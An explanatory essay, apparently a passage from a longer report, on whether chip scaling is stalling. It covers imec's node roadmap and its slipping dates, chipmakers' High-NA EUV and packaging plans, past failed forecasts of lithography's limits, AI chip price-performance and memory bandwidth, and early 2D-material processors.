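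Neither method is close to mass production. In June 2026, imec presented an improved way of connecting to the bottom transistor from the back of the wafer. The bottom transistors carried five times as much current as before, and the share that survived the process rose from 45 to 85 per cent, but a processor needs practically all of its billions of transistors to work. TSMC has gone as far as a ring oscillator, a simple test circuit, made of about 1,000 transistors, according to *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*, a report from Taiwan's UDN.

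imec is also less definite about A7 than a table of nodes suggests. Its September article says that CFETs will enter the roadmap "most likely from A7 onwards", but it lists other options for that node. Chipmakers could push nanosheets to their final limit, or they could split a chip into layers and make each with a different process. In late November, Vandenameele reportedly moved the CFET back to A5 in 2036, because combining all the steps had proved harder than expected. The report is DoNews' *imec推迟CFET商业化时间至2036年0.5nm节点* (2026), a short item that the Chinese site labels as machine-generated, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it fits with what imec had written in September.

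Other accounts of the roadmap give later dates for every node after A10. Mujtaba lists A7 in 2034, A3 in 2040 and A2 in 2043, with a further node in 2046. Both sets of dates put A14 in 2028 and A10 around 2031. After that, the earlier dates are about two and a half years apart and the later ones are three years apart. Mujtaba says the years mark the end of development, not the start of production, which widens the disagreement because production would come later still. imec's September article confirms the order of the designs but gives no years. The earlier dates are somewhat better supported because the 2041 date for A2 comes from Vandenameele's own slide. On the later dates, the 3.25-fold gain would take 15 years, or almost nine years per doubling.

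### What the chipmakers plan

Companies don't have to follow imec's numbers, and actual products already differ from them. Intel's 18A process, its equivalent of N2, has a pitch of 50 nanometres and a cell height of at least 160, so its footprint is about a quarter larger than imec's figure. TSMC's N3 process had a pitch of 45 nanometres in 2023, the pitch imec gives for A14 in 2028.

Chipmakers' plans are about as modest as imec's. TSMC expects to start producing A14 in 2028. Compared with N2, it will be up to 15 per cent faster at the same power, or use up to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. A13, a slightly shrunken A14, will follow a year later and take up 6 per cent less area, raising density by about 6 per cent. Samsung has moved its 1.4-nanometre node to 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*.

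TSMC will make A13 without High-NA EUV machines. These cost about $400 million each, roughly twice as much as the older EUV machines, according to a Reuters report in The Standard from April 2026. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Reuters that getting more out of the existing machines was one of the company's strengths. In September TSMC said it would start using High-NA in mass production in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. Samsung also plans to use it for its 1-nanometre-class nodes from 2030. Intel intends to start earlier, with its 14A node. The company received the first High-NA machine in December 2023, and a second-generation model passed its acceptance tests at Intel's Oregon site two years later.

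TSMC also wants larger masks. High-NA optics shrink the mask's image eightfold in one direction, compared with fourfold in older machines, so an ordinary six-inch mask covers half as much of the wafer in each exposure. A mask twice as long would restore the full area. TSMC plans a pilot line for these masks in 2031 and production by 2033.

TSMC, the world's largest maker of advanced chips, will have waited more than six years after the first delivery before using High-NA in production. The machine worked, but TSMC had cheaper ways to get what it wanted. This fits the physics, which suggests that printing is not what limits how closely today's gates can be spaced. Printing does matter for wires, however. Always Be Curious puts the finest wires at A3 12 to 16 nanometres apart. High-NA machines can print lines about 16 nanometres apart in one exposure, so chipmakers would have to expose some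 layers more than once or buy a Hyper-NA machine, if ASML builds one.

TSMC's plans for packaging are much more ambitious. A package is the housing that connects one or more chips to the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Vera Rubin, an AI product from 2026, has two large computing chips and eight stacks of memory in one package. TSMC says that by 2028 it will be able to join ten large chips and twenty memory stacks. That is five times as many computing chips in about two years, whereas imec's roadmap projects 3.25 times as much logic in the same area over 12 years. Dan Hutcheson of the analysis firm TechInsights told Reuters that Moore's law is changing from a law about one chip to one about many chips in a package.

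However, ten chips need about ten times as much finished silicon as one. Packaging them together makes a more powerful machine and saves the time and energy of sending data between separate packages, but it doesn't make transistors cheaper the way shrinking them once did. Large packages also bend and crack because their materials expand by different amounts when heated. Ian Cutress, an analyst at More Than Moore, said that this had affected Nvidia's Rubin and that TSMC had not explained how it would solve the problem.

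imec's roadmap takes the same turn. Beyond 2030 it has chips built as a stack of layers, with the newest process kept for the logic that benefits from it and older, cheaper processes used for the rest. The interposer, the slab of silicon that sits under the chips and connects them, gains memory of its own. imec expects the rate at which a square millimetre of interposer can supply data from that memory to rise 200-fold between A14 and A2, from 0.01 to 2 terabytes per second. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a gain like that could matter more to users than denser logic. It is also a forecast for 2041, and imec's record with long-range dates is poor.

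### When shrinking was supposed to end

For years the industry shared one official roadmap, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its last edition, dated 2015, predicted that shrinking transistors would stop being economical in 2021, according to HPCwire. The main sponsor, an American trade group, then ended the project, and the engineering society IEEE started a successor. IEEE's *More Moore White Paper* (2016) projected that shrinking would level off around 2024. By about 2020 the successor roadmap and its chairman put the end of shrinking at 2028 or 2029. imec now expects the gate pitch to level off in 2030 or 2031.

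In 11 years, the predicted end has moved back by nine or ten years. The forecasts describe slightly different events. The 2015 date was about cost, the 2016 date was about running out of room on a flat surface, and imec's is about only one dimension, since the wires in its roadmap keep getting closer together until 2038. But anyone who planned for an end in 2021 or 2024 would have been wrong, because TSMC and Intel have both introduced denser processes since then.

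Shrinking has outlasted the 2016 white paper's forecast partly because it has gone more slowly than the paper assumed, so the missed forecast does not necessarily show that forecasters underestimate engineers. The paper expected transistors to have a gate 12 nanometres long and a pitch of 24 nanometres when shrinking ended. The pitch at N2 is about 48 nanometres, twice as large, and imec expects a pitch of 39 nanometres even in 2038.

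The 24-nanometre figure probably depended on vertical transistors, which never arrived. Laid side by side, a 12-nanometre gate and an 11-nanometre contact would leave only 1 nanometre for the two insulating spacers. But the white paper forecast that the industry would move to vertical transistors from around 2021. Current in these flows up and down, so the gate's length takes up no room on the surface. imec's roadmap goes from nanosheets to CFETs without this step. Gate-all-around transistors, which include nanosheets, were also late. The 2015 roadmap forecast them for around 2019, and TSMC's first came with N2 in 2025.

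The 2015 roadmap also objected to people treating the end of one scaling method as the end of Moore's law. It pointed out that the industry had already changed its type of transistor several times and said that stacking would be the next method. This was a fair reply to anyone who expected density to stop rising. But Moore's law was valuable because density rose quickly, doubling every two years. If any increase in density counts as Moore's law, a doubling every seven years would count too.

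### How forecasts of progress have slipped

imec's own earlier roadmaps allow a direct comparison. In 2022 its chief executive at the time, Luc Van den hove, proposed eight to ten more generations at intervals of two to two and a half years, as Singer (2022) reported. An article that imec published in February 2023 repeated the pace and gave 2036 as the date for the 0.2-nanometre node, A2.

| | Forecast in 2022 or early 2023 | Outcome or forecast in 2026 |
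|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2024 | 2025 |
| High-NA EUV in mass production | 2025 or 2026 | 2030 at TSMC and Samsung |
| A7 | about 2030 | 2033 |
| CFETs | about 2032 | 2033, or possibly 2036 |
| A2 | 2036 | 2041, or possibly 2043 |

Everything in the table is late, and the most distant node, A2, has slipped the most. In 2022 it was expected in 2036. In 2025 imec expected it in 2039, according to PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap*. By 2026 the date had moved to 2041, so A2 was no closer than it had been four years earlier. A3 slipped from 2035 to 2038 in little more than a year, according to Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*.

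In 2023 imec brought its planned introduction of CFETs forward to the A10 node in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, but by 2025 it had delayed them to A7. Nanosheets have had to last longer as a result, so imec redesigned them. Its "outer wall forksheet", a nanosheet transistor with an insulating wall that lets neighbouring devices sit closer together, was meant to extend the roadmap to A10 until CFETs were ready, as imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* explains.

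Forecasts of density have done no better. In 2020, imec predicted that density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years. On its current roadmap, the footprint of logic shrinks by a factor of only 1.5 between 2026 and the A10 node in 2030 or 2031, while Moore's law would require a factor of at least 4.

The delays have different causes. CFETs are late because they are hard to make. High-NA is late at TSMC mostly because the company found that it could manage without it. Imec says its joint laboratory with ASML has since shown that the machines can print A10 chips. Roadmaps tend to give a single date for when a machine will be ready and when customers will want to pay for it, although the two dates can differ.

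### Why experts kept predicting the end of optical lithography

The best study of a failed prediction in this industry is Henderson (1994), *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*. It examines why optical lithography still dominated chipmaking in 1994, although experts had been announcing its end since 1977. Optical lithography printed chips with visible or ultraviolet light, while its expected successors used X-rays or electron beams. Henderson collected cost and sales data for every commercial project to develop a lithography machine from 1962 to 1986. Henderson also compiled a technical history from more than a hundred interviews and sent it to people in the industry for correction.

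The experts had based their prediction on physics, putting their own estimates into the standard equation for the smallest printable feature, k₁ × wavelength / aperture. In the late 1970s they took k₁ to be about 1.0 and the largest practical aperture to be 0.167. The machines of the time used light of 436 nanometres, which gives a smallest feature of 2.6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). They doubted that anyone could use wavelengths much shorter than 240 nanometres, which gave a final limit of 1.44 micrometres. They expected X-rays or electron beams to take over by the end of the 1980s.

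The figure of 0.167 looks like a fact about lenses, but it came partly from what customers wanted. A wafer is never perfectly flat or perfectly placed, so the image has to stay sharp a little above and below the ideal plane. This margin, the depth of focus, is 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chipmakers wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature, which with k₁ at 1.0 is wavelength / aperture. So the largest acceptable aperture was the one for which

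0.5 × wavelength / aperture² = 3 × wavelength / aperture

The wavelength cancels, and the aperture comes out at 0.5 / 3, or 0.167.

Nearly every number in this calculation changed. The leading machines in the 1970s focused light with mirrors, which made apertures above 0.167 very hard to reach. From 1978, companies sold machines that used glass lenses, which could have larger apertures. Nikon and Canon entered the business in the early 1980s and made a series of advances that Western firms took years to copy, although experts had thought there was little left to discover about lens-making. Chipmakers also learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the feature size instead of three times as large, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. At a wavelength of 240 nanometres, that alone brought the limit down to 0.48 micrometres. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in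 factories and below 0.5 in laboratories.

By 1994 the accepted limit was about 0.2 micrometres, a seventh of the original figure. Experts then said that optical lithography would need replacing within three or four years, but they were wrong again. Chipmakers did not use its successor, EUV, in mass production until 2019.

Henderson argues that engineers had spent years improving one design in small steps. They came to take the rest of the system for granted, including the lenses, the resists and their customers' habits, and so mistook current performance for an absolute limit. The equation was correct, but it made the prediction look like a result of physics when most of it was an assumption about what other people would fail to improve.

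Improvements in optical machines also hurt the technologies meant to replace them. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, which would have beaten the optical machines of the 1970s, but by 1994 they had to reach about 0.1 to be worth buying. X-ray masks were also more fragile than optical ones and had to be the same size as the finished pattern, whereas an optical mask could be five times that size because the lens shrank the image. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Henderson adds that predictions of a technology's limits can be self-fulfilling if they persuade companies to stop investing in it. Enough companies kept investing in optical lithography to prevent that.

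This is only one case, and Henderson chose it because its outcome was surprising. It still gives a good reason to ask of any predicted limit which of its numbers are set by physics and which by habit. Without a change of wavelength, printing has much less room to improve now than it had in the 1970s. In 1977, k₁ could still fall from 1.0 to its minimum of 0.25, and the aperture could rise from 0.167 to nearly 1 in air, which together left room for a 24-fold improvement. A High-NA machine has a k₁ of about 0.32 and an aperture of 0.55, which leaves room for a factor of only 2.3. A surprise as large as the one Henderson described is therefore no longer possible with EUV light and a single exposure.

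The limit on gate pitch looks more like the earlier limits that engineers overcame. imec's figure of 42 nanometres depends on how small engineers can make the contact, the spacers and the gate, and better materials and designs might shrink all three. But the recent record gives little reason to expect this. In Henderson's case, the end came later than predicted because engineers made features much finer than the experts had thought possible. Since 2015 the end has also come later than predicted, but transistors are spaced twice as far apart as was forecast in 2016.

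A later end to shrinking shortens any stall only if successor technologies are not delayed as well. In 2022, the international roadmap had shrinking end around 2028, and imec planned to introduce atom-thin channels in 2036, about eight years later. Those dates are now about 2031 and 2041, a gap of ten years. imec plans to fill the gap with CFETs, which are still silicon transistors and have also been delayed. If CFETs arrive on time, density will keep rising at the slower pace. Otherwise, chipmakers will have to rely on packaging and any further gains from nanosheets.

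## How computing has fared since scaling began to falter

Forecasts of when shrinking will end have often been wrong, but parts of silicon scaling have already ended, with measurable effects. Clock speeds levelled off around 2004, and by one estimate, transistors stopped getting cheaper in 2011. The past twenty years are therefore a partial test of whether computing depends on shrinking. The test is only partial because transistor density on processors kept rising.

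### From faster clocks to more cores

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second. Asterisk dates the plateau in clock speeds to 2004 and blames gates that had become a single molecule wide. That can't be right, because gates at the time were tens of nanometres long. The real cause was heat. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

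When engineers shrink every dimension of a chip by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each has 1/1.4 of the capacitance. Under Dennard scaling the voltage fell too, so power per area stayed constant even with a clock 1.4 times faster. Once leakage kept engineers from lowering the voltage, the same shrink and clock increase doubled the power per area. Five such generations would have multiplied it by 32, on chips that already gave off about 100 watts per square centimetre. Holding the clock steady limited the increase to a factor of 1.4 per generation, and designers could offset much of that by leaving parts of the chip idle.

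Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two slower cores can do more than one fast core for the same power. If a core runs at 80 per cent of full speed and so needs only 80 per cent of the voltage, its power falls to 0.8³, or about half. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and do 1.6 times the work.

Two cores can run a program twice as fast as one only if programmers can split the work between them. If a tenth of the program has to run one step after another, 16 cores speed it up 6.4 times, and no number of cores can speed it up more than tenfold. Before 2004, an old program ran faster on each new chip without any changes, but afterwards programmers often had to rewrite it to get the extra speed.

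Neil Thompson, an innovation scholar at MIT, studied how the switch to multicore chips affected companies. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), his study relied on the fact that the switch surprised firms and affected them unequally, because only some already ran software that suited several cores. Firms with unsuitable software benefited much less from later improvements in chips. Thompson estimated that each standard deviation of mismatch between software and chips lowered a firm's productivity growth by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year. At 0.6 points a year, a firm one standard deviation worse matched than a rival would be about 6 per cent less productive after a decade.

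Because the study compares firms with one another, it can't measure the loss to the whole economy. Firms with unsuitable software may also have been falling behind for other reasons. Still, the study is evidence that the end of one part of scaling hurt some users even while density kept rising as before.

### Whether transistors stopped getting cheaper

For decades the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year, according to *Measuring Moore's Law*, a working paper by the economist Kenneth Flamm. At those rates, a transistor becomes 9 to 35 times cheaper over ten years.

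The evidence that transistors stopped getting cheaper comes mainly from the consultancy International Business Strategies. According to its figures, reproduced in Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 at the 28-nanometre node and then rose, returning to roughly its 2005 level by the 3-nanometre node. Wafers cost more at newer nodes because they need more exposures and more expensive machines, and if a wafer's cost rises as fast as its transistor density, the transistors get no cheaper.

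Most of the evidence against a plateau comes from Intel, which reported that its cost per transistor was still falling at the 14-nanometre node. The plateau and Intel's report could both be true, because Intel made chips for itself, whereas most other designers bought wafers from a manufacturer that also had to make a profit. Flamm examined Intel's figures alongside other price data and still found a marked slowdown.

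Price statistics are hard to interpret because companies change how they set prices. The official American price index for microprocessors fell by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the index was misleading, because Intel had stopped cutting the price of old chips when it introduced better ones. They compared new chips by performance instead and found that prices were falling much faster. However, their finding is about the price of computing, which can fall even if the price of transistors does not.

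Between 2016 and 2022, buyers of Nvidia's AI chips got far more computation for their money while paying about the same for each transistor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks the industry, lists launch prices of $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. The P100 has about 15 billion transistors and the H100 about 80 billion, so the price per billion transistors rose from roughly $370 to $425. Yet the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar. These prices include memory and Nvidia's profit, so they are a poor guide to manufacturing cost.

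### What a dollar and a watt buy now

The best current measure of price-performance covers 24 models of AI chip sold from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the computing performance of every chip sold and divided it by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval: 36 to 66 per cent), which means it doubled every 1.7 years.

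Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters would give about 40 per cent a year instead of 49. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100, which is also 49 per cent a year. But Epoch AI's overview gives a slower rate across chip generations since the early 2010s, a doubling every 2.5 years, or 32 per cent a year.

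Even the faster of these rates is slower than the annual doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001, but it is still far from a stall.

The 49 per cent figure also leaves out much of the gain from using shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. At the end of 2024, Blackwell's GB200 offered 1.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100, and that gain did not depend on a new generation of transistors, because TSMC made both on versions of the same process.

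Some of the variation in price-performance comes from profit margins rather than engineering. Google's TPU v6e has two and a half times the price-performance of Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large margin. If competition reduced that margin, computing would get cheaper without any technical progress, though this could happen only once.

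Energy efficiency has grown at a similar pace, but Epoch AI's figures conflict. Its overview, updated in November 2026, gives the improvement in leading chips as both 40 per cent a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which would be 29 per cent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) pairs the 40 per cent with a doubling every two years, which is consistent. The overview's own example is closer to the lower rate. Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32 per cent a year. Ho and colleagues used the 2.7-year figure when they estimated that efficiency would reach its ceiling in the mid-2040s.

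### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the slides for a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, shows a much larger improvement in how fast a single Nvidia chip could run a trained AI model. The K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 performed 4,000 trillion ten years later. The slides divide this thousandfold gain among four sources. The figure for sparsity below is the part of the gain that the other three don't account for.

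| Source of the gain | Factor | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | about 16 | Little: formats are down to 4 bits |
| Complex instructions | about 12.5 | Little: most of the overhead has gone |
| Manufacturing process, 28 nm to 5 nm | about 2.5 | Some, at a slower pace |
| Sparsity | about 2 | Perhaps another factor of 2 or 3 |

Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so Nvidia switched from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones. An 8-bit number is a quarter as long as a 32-bit one, and the size of the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, which probably explains the factor of 16. The Next Platform counts the same change as a factor of 4 and attributes a factor of 100 to architecture. Both accounts attribute a factor of 2.5 to the manufacturing process, and their totals agree.

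The gain from instructions comes from reducing overhead, the energy a chip uses to fetch and decode each instruction before it does any arithmetic. Dally estimates that this takes about 20 times as much energy as one 16-bit multiplication and addition. Nvidia therefore introduced instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which cut the overhead to about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic. Removing the rest would save less than 20 per cent of the total.

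Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The H100 can double its speed if half of a network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are zeros in a regular pattern. The figure of 4,000 trillion includes this doubling, so it does not apply to an ordinary network. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers can remove up to 80 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy if the zeros may fall anywhere. Accuracy often collapses if they remove more. Removing 80 per cent would cut the arithmetic at most fivefold, and irregular zeros are harder for a chip to exploit.

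Shorter number formats are the clearest case of a source of gains that engineers can use only once. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, and no format can be shorter than one bit. According to Epoch AI's overview, chipmakers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. Gholami and colleagues agree that 4-bit numbers work well for running models and that anything shorter is much harder. However, Tyson reports in *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* that Dally expects further progress from simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication. An Nvidia test chip reached almost 100 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's efficiency, according to The Next Platform. So there was still room for improvement in 2023, but some of that tenfold gain came from number formats.

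Progress since then has relied on the same sources. In June 2026 Dally put the total gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years, according to a summary of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), and again gave little of the credit to the manufacturing process. The summary adds a new source, putting more than one piece of silicon in a package. Blackwell chips have two large pieces where the H100 had one, and they can use 4-bit numbers where the H100 used 8-bit ones. Those two changes account for about a factor of four of the additional fivefold gain. The second piece of silicon raises the chip's cost, so it improves performance more than price-performance.

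Without shrinking, Nvidia would have lost more than the factor of 2.5, because Dally's figure seems to cover how much faster and more efficient the transistors became, but not how many more of them fit on a chip. The new instructions and number formats made good use of those extra transistors. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors on 5.6 square centimetres. At that density, the H100's 80 billion would take up 63 square centimetres, nearly eight times its actual size and far more than a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

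A rough correction is to assume that performance is proportional to transistor count and divide the thousandfold gain by eight. That leaves about 130-fold over ten years, or a doubling every 1.4 years. The true gain would be lower, because older transistors also use more power. Even so, a freeze in density in 2012 would probably not have stalled AI chips in the following decade. The record is much weaker evidence about a freeze lasting several decades, because Nvidia has now used up most of the gains that would have kept progress going.

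### Memory has fallen behind arithmetic

All of these figures describe how fast a chip can calculate once it has the data. It usually has to fetch that data from separate memory chips, and memory has improved much more slowly. Gholami and colleagues found that, over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the full 20 years, arithmetic speed grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold.

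The H100 can do about 980 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but its five stacks of memory deliver at most 4.1 trillion bytes per second, so it needs to do about 240 operations on each byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights. Each weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, which works out to one operation per byte. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Companies avoid this by answering many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. But the chip also has to store a record of each conversation, which takes up memory.

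Denser logic does not help much with this. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) call running language models a crisis for the industry and expect the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to keep growing. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, a stack of ordinary memory chips. Its price rose 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Ordinary memory roughly halved in price from 2022 to 2025, although all memory prices jumped in 2026 when demand surged.

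Ordinary memory has come closest to a real slowdown in density. Chips holding 8 gigabits appeared in 2014, and Ma and Patterson expect a fourfold increase from there to take more than ten years, whereas earlier fourfold increases took three to six. Yet the bandwidth of a single stack of high-bandwidth memory rose 16-fold between 2013 and 2026, because engineers stacked more layers, ran each connection faster and doubled the number of connections. This supports the view that a slowdown in density need not stop progress, but the rising price shows that the alternatives can be expensive.

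A newer measure suggests that better design can partly make up for the slowdown in scaling. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how many requests the world's AI chips could serve at once if all of them ran AI agents, taking memory and connections into account. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Per chip, the GB300 scores eight times as high as the older H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the measure. These capacities are calculated, and when Epoch AI tested the GB300 with a real model, it got about half the predicted throughput. The next chip, Vera Rubin, should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

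Ma and Patterson suggest several further improvements, none of which needs smaller transistors on the processor. Stacks of flash memory could hold ten times as much as today's high-bandwidth memory, though flash wears out with repeated writing and responds more slowly. Processors placed directly under the memory would use a half to a third as much power to move data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, similarly predicts that future gains will come more from moving less data than from adding arithmetic.

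### The rising cost of each doubling

Even while chip density was doubling on schedule, each doubling took more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' spending on semiconductor research by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, while density kept growing at about the same percentage each year. Each researcher's contribution to density growth therefore halved about once a decade.

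This suggests a steady slowdown rather than the sudden stop in the stall argument. If research effort stopped growing and the trend continued, each doubling of density would take about twice as long as it had ten years earlier, but progress would not depend on one particular breakthrough. imec's roadmap, in which density doubles roughly every seven years, looks more like this slowdown than a sudden stop.

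The 18-fold figure may overstate the fall in research productivity, because companies also spend research money on things that density does not measure, such as better chip designs and lower power. These became more important after 2004. Kressel cites the study and replies that good ideas are not running out. That doesn't contradict the study, which found that progress continued but cost more.

### Who still gets faster computers

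Kressel bases this optimism on other ways to improve computers, including chips with more layers, optical links in place of copper wires, and cloud services that let anyone rent a large machine. Kressel also points out that chips make up a shrinking share of a computer system's cost, while software makes up a growing one. But the essay gives hardly any rates of improvement, and its only clear forecast is that density will double over ten years instead of two.

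Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues made a more concrete case in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020). They started with a simple Python program that took about seven hours to multiply two large tables of numbers. Rewriting it in C, a language closer to the machine's own instructions, made it 47 times faster. They then divided the work among the machine's 18 cores, arranged the data so that the processor seldom had to wait for memory, and used instructions that handle several numbers at once. The final version took 0.4 seconds on the same computer, more than 60,000 times faster than the original.

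Most software will not improve that much. Multiplying tables is unusually easy to divide among cores, and professional programmers already use fast versions of it. Leiserson and colleagues expected such gains to be uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns. The example shows how much waste programmers could leave in their code when every new chip made their programs faster, and removing that waste needs no new hardware.

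Thompson also co-wrote the best-known pessimistic account, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), with Svenja Spanuth. For decades almost everyone bought the same kinds of processor. Their purchases paid for the next generation, which attracted more buyers. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle has reversed, because slower progress makes specialised chips more attractive.

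Suppose a company can design a chip that is ten times faster than a general-purpose processor at one task. General-purpose processors that improve by 50 per cent a year will catch up in under six years, perhaps before the design has paid for itself, but at 10 per cent a year they will take 24 years. When improvement is that slow, more companies will build their own chips, as Google and Amazon have done for AI. The makers of general-purpose processors then lose some of their best customers and have less money to develop the next generation, which slows progress further and drives more customers away.

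Users with large, regular calculations benefit from special chips. Those with too little demand to justify a special chip, or with programs that are hard to divide, are left with processors that improve slowly. Thompson's study of firms found an early form of the same split. AI companies are among the users who benefit, so the growth of 49 per cent a year in AI chips is compatible with Thompson and Spanuth's argument. That figure does not measure the pace of computing in general.

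## Laboratory prototypes of silicon's possible successors

Extra cores, shorter number formats and specialised designs all improved silicon chips. Researchers have also built small computers, or parts of computers, from other materials or on other principles. Some prototypes replace only the transistor's channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. Others replace the whole transistor, or keep it and change how circuits use energy.

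### Channels a few atoms thick

A two-dimensional (2D) transistor switches the same way as a silicon one, but its channel is a sheet of crystal one to three atoms thick. Most researchers use molybdenum disulfide, a layer of molybdenum atoms between two layers of sulphur atoms. It is about 0.7 nanometres thick, according to imec. Graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, is thinner, but it conducts so well that a gate can't turn it off.

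Silicon channels thinner than about 3 nanometres slow electrons down, which limits how short the gate can be. A sheet of molybdenum disulfide has no broken chemical bonds on its surface, and electrons still move fairly freely through a single layer.

The first processor made from a 2D material, built in 2017, had 115 transistors, according to the review *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026). The largest, RV32-WUJI, runs standard 32-bit instructions on 5,900 transistors (Ao, Zhou and colleagues, *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors*, 2025). Its developers tested it at 1 kilohertz on two sums, 1946 + 25 and 1971 + 53, according to Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025). It handles one bit at a time, so a 32-bit addition takes 32 clock cycles, which at that speed allows about 31 additions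 a second. At the reported 0.43 milliwatts, each addition uses about 14 microjoules, some 20 million times as much as an H100 uses for a 16-bit operation.

RV32-WUJI has only n-type transistors, so its circuits draw current even when idle. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues combined n-type molybdenum disulfide with p-type tungsten diselenide in *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* (2025), reducing power consumption to picowatts (trillionths of a watt). Their computer has a single instruction, a kind of subtraction, from which programmers can build any other operation. In 2026 Nanjing University, Suzhou Laboratory and Huawei presented a computer with more than 1,400 transistors, according to Electronics For You's *2D chip opens new path for computing*. The regional news site BB.LV reports the computer's clock speed in *Chinese Electronics Engineers Invented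 a Revolutionary 2D Chip* (2026).

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2D processor | 2017 | 115 | 2–20 kHz (estimated) |
| RV32-WUJI | 2025 | 5,900 | 1 kHz |
| One-instruction computer | 2025 | about 2,000 | up to 25 kHz |
| Magic-1000 | 2026 | more than 1,400 | 43 kHz |

Nvidia's B200 AI chip has 208 billion transistors, about 35 million times as many as RV32-WUJI, which is a gap of 25 doublings. The record transistor count for 2D processors doubled every 1.4 years between 2017 and 2025, and at that pace it would reach the B200's count around 2060. This extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, because silicon's transistor counts could grow only as fast as lithography improved, whereas 2D chips can use machines that already print billions of transistors. The count could jump once individual 2D transistors are reliable enough.

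The speed gap is almost as large, because AI chips run at around 2 gigahertz. Trakarnvanich and colleagues also compare 2D processors with the first silicon ones, but give the difference as about 100-fold in one place and 100,000-fold in another. Intel's 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors, ran at up to 740 kilohertz, 740 times as fast as RV32-WUJI but only 17 times as fast as Magic-1000.

Transistors made from 2D materials can run faster than these computers do. RV32-WUJI's channels are 3 micrometres long, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute their computer's low speed to unwanted capacitance. Trakarnvanich and colleagues report that stacked 2D transistors have reached 91.5 megahertz in a simple test circuit.

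In June 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC presented 2D transistors with gates 50 nanometres apart and channels as short as 28 nanometres, about a hundredth of the length of RV32-WUJI's. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route for industry-ready 2D-material-based transistors* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of them worked, with at least 100,000 times as much current when on as when off. The same wafer held both n-type and p-type transistors.

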